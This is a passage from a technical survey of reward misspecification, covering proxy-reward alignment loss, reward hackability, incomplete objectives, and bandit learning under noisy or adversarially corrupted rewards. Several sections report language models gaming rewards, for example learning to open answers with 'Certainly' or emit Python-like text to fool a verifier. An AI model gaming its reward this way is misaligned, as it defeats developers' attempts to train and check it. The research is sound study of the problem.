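Developers often fine-tune a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, called the base model. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. The optimal solution multiplies the base model's probability of each response by exp(r̂/λ), where r̂ is the reward model's score for that response, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller λ therefore means stronger optimisation.

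Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, used this solution to derive a closed formula for the true reward lost by aligning to the proxy instead of to r*. For a given prompt, let e be the proxy reward minus the true reward of a response. Then

loss = Cov( r*, w · [1 − exp(e/λ) / E*[exp(e/λ)]] ), with w = exp(r*/λ) / E[exp(r*/λ)].

The covariance and E are taken over the base model's responses, and E* over those of a model aligned to r*. The factor w is how much more likely a response becomes under correct alignment. The bracket compares this with how much more likely the response becomes under alignment to the proxy. If e is the same for all responses, the bracket is zero and so is the loss, as in the bandit.

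Suppose the base model gives responses A and B with equal probability, and the responses have the same proxy and true rewards as the two arms above. With λ = 10, alignment hardly changes the model, and the loss is 0.01. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.10. With λ = 0.1, the model aligned to the proxy gives A 95 per cent of the time, the model aligned to the true reward gives A less than 1 per cent of the time, and the loss is 0.47.

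In the example, the loss levels off at 0.5, the difference between the true rewards of A and B, so it doesn't always grow exponentially with the error and with 1/λ, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe it that way. Their upper bound on the loss is a constant times the standard deviation of r* times the root mean squared error, both measured on the base model's responses. The constant does grow exponentially with 1/λ. For rewards of at most 1 in size, it can be as large as exp(2/λ)/λ, which is about 7.4 at λ = 1 and about 5 billion at λ = 0.1. Under strong optimisation, the bound therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss even when the average error is tiny.

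They also use the bound to study averaging several reward models. If the models' errors are independent and average to zero, the loss from using the mean of n models shrinks to zero at a rate of 1/√n. If the models share a bias, perhaps because they all started from the same base model, averaging only makes the aligned model converge on that bias.

The formula describes the exact optimum of the penalised objective, and practical training may stop well short of it. In the paper's experiments on summarisation and safety, three standard training algorithms, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell substantially below the best achievable trade-off between reward and divergence. Drawing many responses and keeping the one with the highest score came close to that trade-off, but needed almost 10,000 draws per prompt at the largest divergences. The three algorithms may therefore lose a different amount of true reward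 to a faulty proxy than the formula gives.

### Errors that speed up training

The sum of e(aₜ) − e(a*) can also be negative. Underrating an arm that is not the best never raises the bound on true regret, and it can help a learner that would otherwise keep choosing that arm.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that this happens in policy-gradient training, the usual method for training language models by reinforcement learning. The method adjusts the model's parameters in small steps in the direction that raises expected reward. In their simplest setting, the score that determines an output's probability changes at a rate equal to

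(current probability of the output) × (its reward − the current average reward).

The score of a common, mediocre output can therefore grow much faster than that of a rare, excellent one. Suppose an excellent output has reward 1 and probability 0.01, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.2, and the rest are bad, with reward −1. The average reward is −0.62. The mediocre output's score grows at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, and the excellent one's at 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016. Once nearly all the probability is on the mediocre output, the average is close to 0.8 and progress almost stops. If the proxy instead gives the mediocre output −1, its score falls from the start and probability moves straight to the excellent one. Their theorem shows that the time saved has no upper limit as the initial probability of the excellent output tends to zero.

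A test with a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed the same effect. Each prompt contained two instructions. When one was much easier for the model at the start, giving partial credit, with half the reward for each instruction followed, could lead it to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both. In other cases, partial credit worked as well or better.

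The theorem covers a single prompt, a simple model and exact gradients. It concerns only the speed of learning, since the helpful proxy still ranks the best output first and so doesn't change the final result. Shang and colleagues also tried to use the theory to build a better test of reward models, one that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. The test usually predicted the result of training better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but in their main experiments its correlation with that result stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

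### When a proxy can be hacked

All the bounds so far depend on the size of the errors. Another approach is to ask which proxies are safe however hard, and by whatever route, a learner optimises them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′),

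where Ĵ and J* are the expected totals of proxy and true reward. In other words, a step from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes things worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never prefers a worse choice even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be unhackable or hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it prefers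 cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the third.

These examples use deterministic policies. If policies can also choose actions at random, almost no proxy is safe. Two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all such policies only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. For example, consider a bandit whose three arms have true means of 0, 0.6 and 1 and proxy means of 0, 0.4 and 1. Both rewards put the arms in the same order. But a policy that tosses a coin between the first and third arms earns 0.5 under either reward, which is better than the middle arm under the proxy and worse under the true reward. In general, expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so a small change to a policy that mixes all the actions can always raise one reward and lower the other, unless the rewards meet one of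 the two conditions above.

Hackability can matter little for regret. In the same bandit, the proxy is hackable, yet a no-regret learner that uses it settles on the third arm, which is the best under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. They chose it because training methods may stop at policies that are far from optimal, and nobody can predict which policies those will be.

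Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement "clearly too restrictive". Their definition starts from a reference policy and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that is best under the proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy. A designer can hope to avoid reward hacking in this sense, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that its corrected proxy does so. The definition leaves out some failures, though. If the reference policy picks A or B at random, the proxy in the first example is negatively correlated with the true reward, so the definition does not treat it as a reasonable proxy or count optimising it as reward hacking.

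### Objectives that leave something out

Optimising a hackable proxy can do harm, but it need not. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which harm is inevitable. In its model, the world has L attributes, which for a video site might include advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. People's utility rises with every attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and a robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

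If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the robot could improve its score by lowering it and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

In the video site example, utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when all four attributes are 5. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The site starts with these two at 2 and the other two at about 6.8, which gives a utility of 17.6. As revenue and engagement rise together along the resource limit, true utility first climbs to 20 and then falls. If no attribute can drop below zero, utility ends at 14.1, lower than at the start.

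By their main theorem, the final loss can be arbitrarily large if and only if, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Compact here means that no attribute can go to infinity in either direction while utility stays at or above u. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, utility ends at or below u provided that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough. The condition fails if two attributes trade one for one, so that utility and resource use are both their sum, because the robot can then keep raising one and lowering the other without changing utility or resource use.

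How bad the outcome gets therefore depends on how far the neglected attributes can fall, which the theorem takes as given. In the video example, the floor at zero keeps the loss modest. In the model, all attributes also compete for the same resources. An attribute that improves along with those in the proxy, or that the robot cannot affect, would not fall in this way.

### How much information a safe objective needs

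Giving the robot a longer list of attributes would help. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a lower bound, in bits, on how much a designer would have to specify to make strong optimisation safe. They study consequentialist rewards, meaning rewards that depend only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

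Marklund and his co-authors define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or about r*. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value V̄ is the best expected true reward when a fully informed agent maximises a reward function that carries no information about r*. A very capable robot might rearrange the world to suit a random reward function, and the result would probably be terrible for people. They set a safety threshold V† between the two values and call anything below it catastrophic.

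The bound involves two more quantities. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures how many bits the proxy carries about the true reward, and a designer who sends the agent a message of fixed length must use at least that many. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. If p is the largest attainability of any outcome and σ̄ is the standard deviation of true reward in the primordial case, then an agent that reaches the safety threshold must have a proxy with

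I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 ),

where KL is the divergence between two coins with those probabilities of heads.

A toy case illustrates the form. Suppose each outcome is independently safe with probability 0.01. Divide the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups, and suppose the environment makes only one group attainable, but the designer does not know which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the attainable group, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group. Raising the chance that a group's top-ranked outcome is safe from 1 to 90 per cent takes at least 5.5 bits of information. Learning about one group reveals nothing about another, so the 1,000 groups together require at least about 5,500 bits.

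For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These numbers don't come from the theorem. If the two coins have probabilities 0.5 and 0.001, and no outcome has an attainability above one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. Collecting that much information about human preferences would be hard, since most of the bits in a data set are about other things, but it is not obviously impossible.

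The result depends most heavily on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. In reality, one fact, such as whether people survive, affects the value of a great many outcomes. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes with the same reward into cells, and gives the same bound with the attainability of cells in place of single outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that p stays tiny because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. That is plausible for narrow cells, but an agent can almost always reach some outcome in a very broad cell, even if each particular outcome in it is nearly impossible to arrange. In that case 1/p is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. The strength of the bound in practice therefore depends on how far human values generalise from one outcome to another.

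The theorem also requires that the designer fix the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, and that the agent maximise the proxy perfectly. If the last condition is relaxed by limiting how far the agent may move from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, even a proxy carrying very few bits can bring the agent above V₀. This holds as long as there is a positive probability that some of those policies are truly better than others. Quantilisation limits optimisation in a similar way.

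The primordial value is an awkward baseline, as the same researchers later concluded. It depends on what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would do, which is far from obvious and is close to the point in dispute. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replaced both reference points. The baseline value V∅ is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected return of a sequence of states that is independent of r* and comes from the probability distribution with the shortest computer program. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

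V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V∅.

η is the fraction of the difference between the two values that the agent has destroyed. In the grid example, human activity gives a baseline value of about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. A more lifelike example is the video game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks. The simplest distributions fill the world with random blocks or with empty air, and either would destroy everything the players had built.

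The new definition still depends on the choice of programming language, since a contrived language could give a thriving city the shortest program. It also makes it harder to accept the earlier theorem's condition that r* is independent of which outcomes are attainable. In the later paper, Marklund and colleagues stress that people have already shaped the world to suit themselves, so its present state carries information about what they want. The futures an agent can reach from that state presumably carry some of that information too.

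The case for a new scale applies equally to regret, which measures the distance from the best policy, not whether an agent has done good or harm. A learner that settles on arm A has a true regret of 0.5 per round. Its true reward of 0.1 per round could be a small benefit or a disaster, depending on what would have happened if nobody had used the learner.

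## Random noise and corruption with a limited budget

Incorrect rewards do a bandit learner no lasting harm if the arm with the highest true mean also has the highest observed mean. Some kinds of random error guarantee this. Other errors can temporarily reverse the ranking, but a learner can recover if the total error is limited and it never relies too heavily on its early observations.

### Random flips of a 0/1 reward

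Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, and a faulty sensor misreads a 1 as a 0 with probability e₁ and a 0 as a 1 with probability e₀, whichever arm the learner pulls. An arm with true mean μ(a) then has the observed mean

μ̂(a) = (1 − e₁)·μ(a) + e₀·(1 − μ(a)) = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)·μ(a).

If e₀ + e₁ is below 1, the observed mean rises with the true mean, so the best arm still has the highest observed mean. The flips shrink the gaps between arms by the factor J = 1 − e₀ − e₁. If e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.1, arms with true means of 0.9 and 0.6 have observed means of 0.73 and 0.52, and the gap falls from 0.3 to 0.21. UCB1 then needs about twice as many pulls to tell the arms apart, and over 10,000 rounds the bound on its true regret rises from 247 to about 500. If e₀ + e₁ equals 1, all arms have the same observed mean, and if it exceeds 1, their ranking reverses.

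A learner that knows the error rates can also remove the bias. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with a corrected one:

- for an observed 1, record (1 − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁);
- for an observed 0, record −e₀ / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

With the rates above, the learner records 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 when it observes a 1 and −0.1/0.7 = −0.143 when it observes a 0. When the true reward is 1, the average recorded value is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. When the true reward is 0, the average is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

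In a bandit, the correction rescales every arm's average in the same way, so the learner can find the best arm without it. The correction matters more when the agent controls how long a task lasts. Suppose a robot's true reward is 1 for reaching a door, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. If the robot goes straight to the door, it receives 0.8 on average because the sensor misses one success in five. If it wanders for 100 steps, it receives about 10 from false readings. After the correction, each step of wandering earns zero on average.

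The correction also matters when there are more than two levels of reward. Suppose arm A always pays 0.6, while arm B pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the sensor reads half of all 0.6s as 0. A's observed mean is 0.3 and B's is 0.5, so the ranking reverses even though the sensor applies the same error rates to both arms. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework* (2024) also models general reward perturbations that can change which policy is optimal. Wang and his co-authors handle several levels with a matrix C whose entry in row j and column k is the probability of observing level k when the true level is j. If R is the list of true levels, the corrected values are C⁻¹R. In the example, this means recording 1.2 for an observed 0.6, which restores A's mean to 0.6.

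Making the records unbiased increases their variance. Wang and colleagues prove that a version of Q-learning needs at most on the order of 1/det(C)² times as many samples as it would with true rewards. For 0/1 rewards the determinant is J, so the factor is about 2 in the sensor example and 100 if both error rates are 0.45.

Finding the error rates is harder. Wang and colleagues estimate them by observing the same state and action repeatedly and inferring the true reward from the results, which works only if that true reward is always the same. If true rewards are random, an observed mean of 0.73 could come from a noisy arm with a true mean of 0.9 or from a clean arm with a mean of 0.73. In their experiments with the training algorithm PPO on five Atari games, correcting the rewards raised the average score by 84.6 per cent at an error rate of 10 per cent, and by 80.8 per cent at 30 per cent.

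### Errors that depend on the action

If the error rates differ between arms, the formula becomes

μ̂(a) = e₀(a) + (1 − e₀(a) − e₁(a))·μ(a),

and the observed mean no longer has to rise with the true mean. The counter that missed four in ten clicks on the better headline had e₁ = 0.4 for one arm and 0 for the other. A correction with a single pair of rates cannot repair this, because it puts every arm's average through the same increasing function and leaves their order as it was. Separate rates would work, since 0.54/0.6 = 0.9, but to learn them someone would have to check true rewards for each arm.

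That is impractical for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible answers. Developers often train models on mathematics and programming with a verifier, a program that checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that on a standard set of maths problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. If these errors were random, J would be about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge.

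Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to this kind of training. They treat it as a bandit whose arms are ways of answering a prompt, and they assume the algorithm GRPO, which samples several answers and compares the reward of each with the group's average. If p is the probability of a bad answer, it changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If J is positive, bad answers die out, and noise affects only how long this takes. If J is zero, training drifts without improving, and if J is negative, bad answers take over. Training runs on Python tasks with artificial noise changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

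The formula describes unlimited training without some of the usual restraints on the model. In actual runs, noise can also lower the final score. In the Python experiments, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 with clean rewards and scores of 16.0 and 14.6 at J = 0.3, the lower one when the noise was mostly false positives. They also cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72 per cent on the maths problems when the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were flipped, compared with 76 per cent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

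Corrections like Wang's exist for language models too. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates one pair of error rates from a small set of checked answers, and assumes that the chance of a flipped reward depends only on whether the answer is truly correct. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel any such correction made beforehand, so developers have to apply it afterward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes another such correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

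Their own experiments concern errors that depend on the answer. They trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that was correct except that it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then do mostly correct sums, but accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct verifier. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. (The percentages are as Gupta and Joshi quote them.) Random flips, and a verifier that rejected correct answers in one common format, mostly just delayed learning.

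In bandit terms, answers containing the word are an arm with an observed mean of 1, whatever its true mean. A small average error at the start does not protect against such an arm, or against a reward model that overrates one rare kind of answer. Egashira and colleagues found that collapse was possible even when the initial rate of false positives was very low. It depended on how often the model produced the word at first and how much reward it gained by doing so. The model did not exploit a word that the verifier accepted only half the time.

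Not every error of this kind is exploitable. Gupta and Joshi cite a run on programming tasks in which incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new tasks almost unchanged. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) notes that correcting for errors requires knowing their rates, while predicting the effect of systematic errors requires knowing what form they take.

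### A budget for corruption

Lykouris and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the errors. An adversary decides where to put them, and the theory measures only their total. Each round of the model has four steps:

1. The learner chooses a probability for each arm.
2. Each arm draws a true reward, rₜ(a), from its fixed distribution.
3. The adversary, who knows these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened earlier, may change any of the rewards.
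4. The learner draws an arm and observes its reward after the change, r̂ₜ(a).

The corruption level is

C = Σₜ maxₐ | r̂ₜ(a) − rₜ(a) |.

Because of the maximum, changing several arms in one round uses no more of the budget than the largest change alone, and a change counts even if the learner pulls a different arm. The adversary does not know which arm the learner will pull, and the learner does not know C.

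Click fraud is one motivation for studying this setting. A company can make a rival's advert look unpopular by sending bots to search for terms that trigger it and never click. If the bots turn 100 clicks into non-clicks, C is 100. The advertiser cares about real customers, so regret here means true pseudo-regret, computed from the means μ(a). Computing regret from the corrupted rewards instead changes the bounds by at most O(C).

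### Why arm elimination fails

Arm elimination permanently drops an arm once its confidence interval falls below another arm's, which takes only on the order of log T pulls. An adversary who corrupts the rewards from those pulls can make the algorithm drop the best arm and play worse ones for all remaining rounds.

Suppose the K = 2 arms again have means 0.9 and 0.6, with a horizon of T = 100,000 rounds and a permitted failure probability δ of 1 per cent. Lykouris and colleagues use intervals that extend √(ln(2KT/δ)/n) either side of the average after n pulls. The adversary changes the better arm's reward to 0 each time the learner pulls it. That arm's observed average is then 0 and the other's is about 0.6, so the intervals separate when √(17.5/n) falls below 0.3, after about 195 pulls of each arm. The learner then drops the better arm for good, so it can't discover the mistake. The adversary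 has used about 175 of its budget, and the learner loses 0.3 in nearly every round, or about 29,900 in total.

UCB1 never drops an arm permanently, but an adversary needs even less corruption to mislead it. An arm with an average of 0 gets another pull only when its bonus exceeds roughly 0.6, which happens about 60 times in 100,000 rounds. The adversary can spoil all of those pulls with a total corruption of about 55.

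Corruption totalling C can move the average of n pulls by at most C/n. A learner that knows an upper limit on C can therefore widen each confidence interval by that limit divided by n, and with high probability it will never eliminate the best arm. However, the wider intervals make it slower to eliminate worse arms, even when no rewards have been corrupted.

### The layered race

Lykouris and colleagues avoid this problem by subsampling. Suppose first that C is known. The learner runs two copies of arm elimination, a fast one with ordinary confidence intervals and a slow one that it uses in a random 1/C of the rounds. The adversary can't tell in advance which rounds those are, so however it distributes the corruption, the slow copy is exposed to at most 1 on average. With probability 1 − δ the slow copy is exposed to at most ln(1/δ) + 3, and slightly wider intervals are enough to allow for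 that. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays one that the slow copy still has.

When the corruption budget C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies of the algorithm, called layers, and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ in each round. Layer 1 settles on an arm quickly but has little protection against corruption. Each later layer is half as fast as the one before it and tolerates twice as much corruption. When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too. If C is 100, layer 7 is used in about one round in 128 and receives a total corruption of about 0.8 on average. It therefore almost certainly keeps the best arm, and it eventually removes the bad arms from the faster layers.

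Until then, the faster layers may be playing a bad arm. Layer 7 has to pull that arm about log T / Δ² times before dropping it, it pulls up to K arms in turn, and it gets only about one round in C. The bad arm can therefore survive for about KC log T / Δ² rounds, each with a loss of Δ. Leaving out logarithms, the total regret is of order

KC · Σₐ 1/Δ(a),

where the sum runs over the bad arms.

### BARBAR

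Gupta and colleagues replaced the multiplication by C with an addition. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never eliminates an arm. It works in epochs, blocks of rounds that grow longer, and keeps an estimate of every arm's gap, which starts at 1. In epoch m it does the following:

1. It plans λ / (gap estimate)² pulls for each arm, where λ is a constant that depends on the logarithm of K and log T. The length of the epoch is the sum of these numbers.
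2. In every round it draws an arm at random, with probability proportional to the planned pulls.
3. At the end it divides each arm's total reward in this epoch by its planned pulls, to get an average.
4. It subtracts a sixteenth of each arm's old gap estimate from that arm's average and takes the highest result as a cautious estimate of the best mean.
5. Each arm's new gap estimate is this number minus the arm's average, or 2^−m if that is larger.

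BARBAR pulls every arm about λ times or more in each epoch, so it always has a chance to correct a low estimate of a good arm. It also discards the averages from earlier epochs, so old corruption affects it only through the latest gap estimates.

The table shows the planned pulls, in multiples of λ, for the arms with means 0.9 and 0.6, ignoring random variation. In the last two columns, an adversary sets the better arm's reward to 0 throughout epoch 4.

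| Epoch | Better arm, no attack | Worse arm, no attack | Better arm, attack | Worse arm, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 13.8 | 16 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 64 | 12.4 | 64 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 256 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 256 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 11.4 | 1,024 | 14.4 |

The attack works for one epoch. In epoch 5 the learner plays the worse arm almost all the time and loses about 77λ. But its 2.9λ pulls of the better arm are enough to show that the arm's reward is 0.9, and by epoch 6 the learner has almost completely recovered. The attack also takes a lot of corruption, about 69λ, because the adversary cannot predict the draws and has to spoil the better arm in all 76λ rounds of epoch 4.

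The proof generalises this balance. If an adversary uses Cₘ of corruption in an epoch of N rounds, an arm pulled in a fraction q of the rounds receives about qCₘ of it, spread over qN pulls. The corruption therefore shifts the arm's average by about Cₘ/N, and with high probability the total error is at most 2Cₘ/N plus the ordinary sampling error. The adversary needs a lot of corruption to mislead the learner in a long epoch. It needs less in a short epoch, but the effect lasts only for a short stretch afterwards.

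With more arms the damage can be greater. Suppose one arm pays 1, the others pay 0, and the adversary sets the good arm to 0 for an entire epoch of length C. All arms now look equally good, so BARBAR plans the maximum number of pulls for each and the next epoch is about K times as long. It pulls each of the K − 1 bad arms about C times, for a regret of about (K − 1)C. Gupta and colleagues prove that the regret is never worse than the order of

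KC + Σₐ 1/Δ(a),

again without logarithms.

For ten arms, nine of them with a gap of 0.1, the sum of the inverse gaps is 90. With C = 100, the bound is 10 × 100 × 90 = 90,000 for the layered race and 1,000 + 90 = 1,090 for BARBAR. A learner that always played a bad arm would take 900,000 rounds to lose 90,000. Both bounds leave out logarithms and large constants. In the two-arm example, λ is about 10,600 for a million rounds and a failure probability of 1 per cent, so the first epoch alone lasts more than 21,000 rounds.

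### No learner can avoid a loss of order C

Some dependence on C is unavoidable. Gupta and colleagues prove this with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads. Each swap adds 1 to the corruption, so the expected corruption is C. The learner sees 0 or 1 with equal probability whichever arm it pulls, so it can't learn from these rounds which arm is better. If the better arm was chosen at random, the learner picks the wrong one half the time and loses 1 each time, so it loses C on average, even if it knows C.

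The swaps depend on coin tosses, so they may use more than the budget C on a particular run. An adversary with a strict limit can instead change both rewards to 1/2. This uses exactly 1/2 unit of the budget per round, so the adversary can continue for 2C rounds and cause the same loss.

### The best current bounds

BARBAR has an extra factor of K because the adversary can lengthen an epoch. Hu and Chen (2025) remove this factor in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* by fixing the epoch lengths in advance. Their algorithm, BARBAT, sets the number of pulls for most arms as BARBAR does and gives all the remaining rounds to the arm with the best average in the previous epoch. Each epoch is at most 14/3 times as long as the one before, so corrupting an epoch of length C can add regret of only a few times C in the next. According to Hu and Chen, a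 2021 algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin already had the right dependence on C and one fewer logarithmic factor than BARBAT, but it has to solve an optimisation problem in every round.

Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, study SAMBA, a still simpler method that stores only each arm's current probability and updates it after every reward. They call its bound asymptotically optimal because it grows linearly with C and with log T, but the bound divides C by the smallest gap. The method also needs a step size below a limit that depends on that gap, which the learner usually doesn't know.

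| Algorithm | Bound without logarithms | Ten arms, nine gaps of 0.1, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Layered race | KC · Σ 1/Δ | 90,000 |
| SAMBA | C/Δ + K/Δ | 1,100 |
| BARBAR | KC + Σ 1/Δ | 1,090 |
| BARBAT | C + Σ 1/Δ + K/Δ | 290 |
| Zimmert and Seldin | C + Σ 1/Δ | 190 |

A stronger adversary sees which arm the learner has drawn before changing the reward. This is dangerous for algorithms such as Exp3, which divide each reward by the probability of the draw. If an arm has probability 0.01, a change of 1 in its reward becomes a change of 100 in the estimate, and the adversary can save its budget for those rounds. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) solves this problem for linear bandits, where d numbers describe each action and the reward is a weighted sum of them. For K actions and a known C, the regret is of order √(dT log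 K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best known rate without corruption, and the second matches a lower bound. For linear contextual bandits with fixed weights, *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) cites an optimal bound of order d√T + dC.

Similar guarantees exist for Markov decision processes. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) lists results for episodic tasks in which the adversary corrupts rewards, transitions or both, including a bound of order √T + C for corrupted transitions. When the learner has only a fixed data set, the natural budget is the fraction ε of records that an attacker may alter. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies several agents learning from people's preferences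 between trajectories. Its error bound grows almost in proportion to ε if the data cover all kinds of behaviour. If the data cover only an equilibrium and the ways a single agent might depart from it, the bound grows with √ε, so altering 1 per cent of the records can add on the order of 0.1 to the bound instead of 0.01.

### Errors that never stop

Each of the bandit bounds keeps regret sublinear only if C grows more slowly than T. Gupta and colleagues consider an adversary who corrupts each round with a fixed probability η. Regret is then of order ηT plus the usual gap terms, so the average loss per round does not tend to zero. With η = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of about 100 over 10,000 rounds and 10,000 over a million.

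A persistent error on one arm has the same effect. In the earlier example, arm A had a true mean of 0.1 and an observed mean of 0.9, which requires an average corruption of at least 0.8 per round. C is therefore at least 0.8T, but a learner that plays A in every round loses only 0.5T, so the guarantee is vacuous. No algorithm can fix this, because a learner that observes means of 0.9 and 0.6 gets the same data as it would if those were the true means.

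C can also be large when the errors are harmless, because it measures their size but not their direction. On the arms with means 0.9 and 0.6, the faulty sensor with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 adds about 0.32 to C per round if it errs independently on each arm. After 10,000 rounds C is about 3,200, yet UCB1 still finds the better arm. A budget on the total suits a burst of false clicks, but when a scoring rule is wrong in the same place every time, as in the lagoon, it is more useful to limit the number of states where the reward is wrong.

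## Which reward regret counts, and how altered rewards steer a learner

The bounds for BARBAR and its successors limit true regret, which compares arms by their mean rewards before any alteration. Other papers on corrupted bandits measure regret in the altered rewards. The two kinds of bound can look alike, but a learner can satisfy the second and still lose half of the true reward available.

### Three formulas for regret

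Lykouris and colleagues, who introduced the corruption level C, count rewards as they stand after the adversary has changed them:

observed regret = maxₐ Σₜ [ r̂ₜ(a) − r̂ₜ(aₜ) ].

Gupta and colleagues count the true means:

true regret = Σₜ [ μ* − μ(aₜ) ].

They also discuss a version that leaves out every round in which the adversary changed anything:

clean-round regret = maxₐ Σ [ r̂ₜ(a) − r̂ₜ(aₜ) ], summed over unaltered rounds only.

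The appropriate formula depends on what the alteration did. Lykouris and colleagues give two examples from a site that recommends restaurants. In one, competitors post fake reviews. The food is as good as before, so the site should care about true regret. In the other, building work next door makes a restaurant less pleasant for a few weeks. Diners have a worse evening, so the altered reward is the one that matters. Click fraud, the leading example in the same paper, is like the fake reviews. Gupta and colleagues conclude that observed regret is "arguably not the 'correct' notion" for such cases.

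In any round, the adversary can shift the difference between two arms' rewards by at most twice its largest change to a single arm. Apart from random variation in the draws, observed and true regret therefore differ by at most 2C. The choice of measure matters mainly for bounds smaller than C.

### Swapped rewards over 10,000 rounds

The coin-toss swaps that Gupta and colleagues use for their lower bound also show how the three formulas differ. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the swaps continue for 10,000 rounds, so that C is about 5,000.

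Since the observed rewards carry no information about which arm is good, the learner pulls the left arm n times on average under either labelling. Its expected true regret is 10,000 − n if the left arm is good and n if the right arm is good. These add up to 10,000, so at least one of them is 5,000 or more. This holds for every learner, including Exp3.

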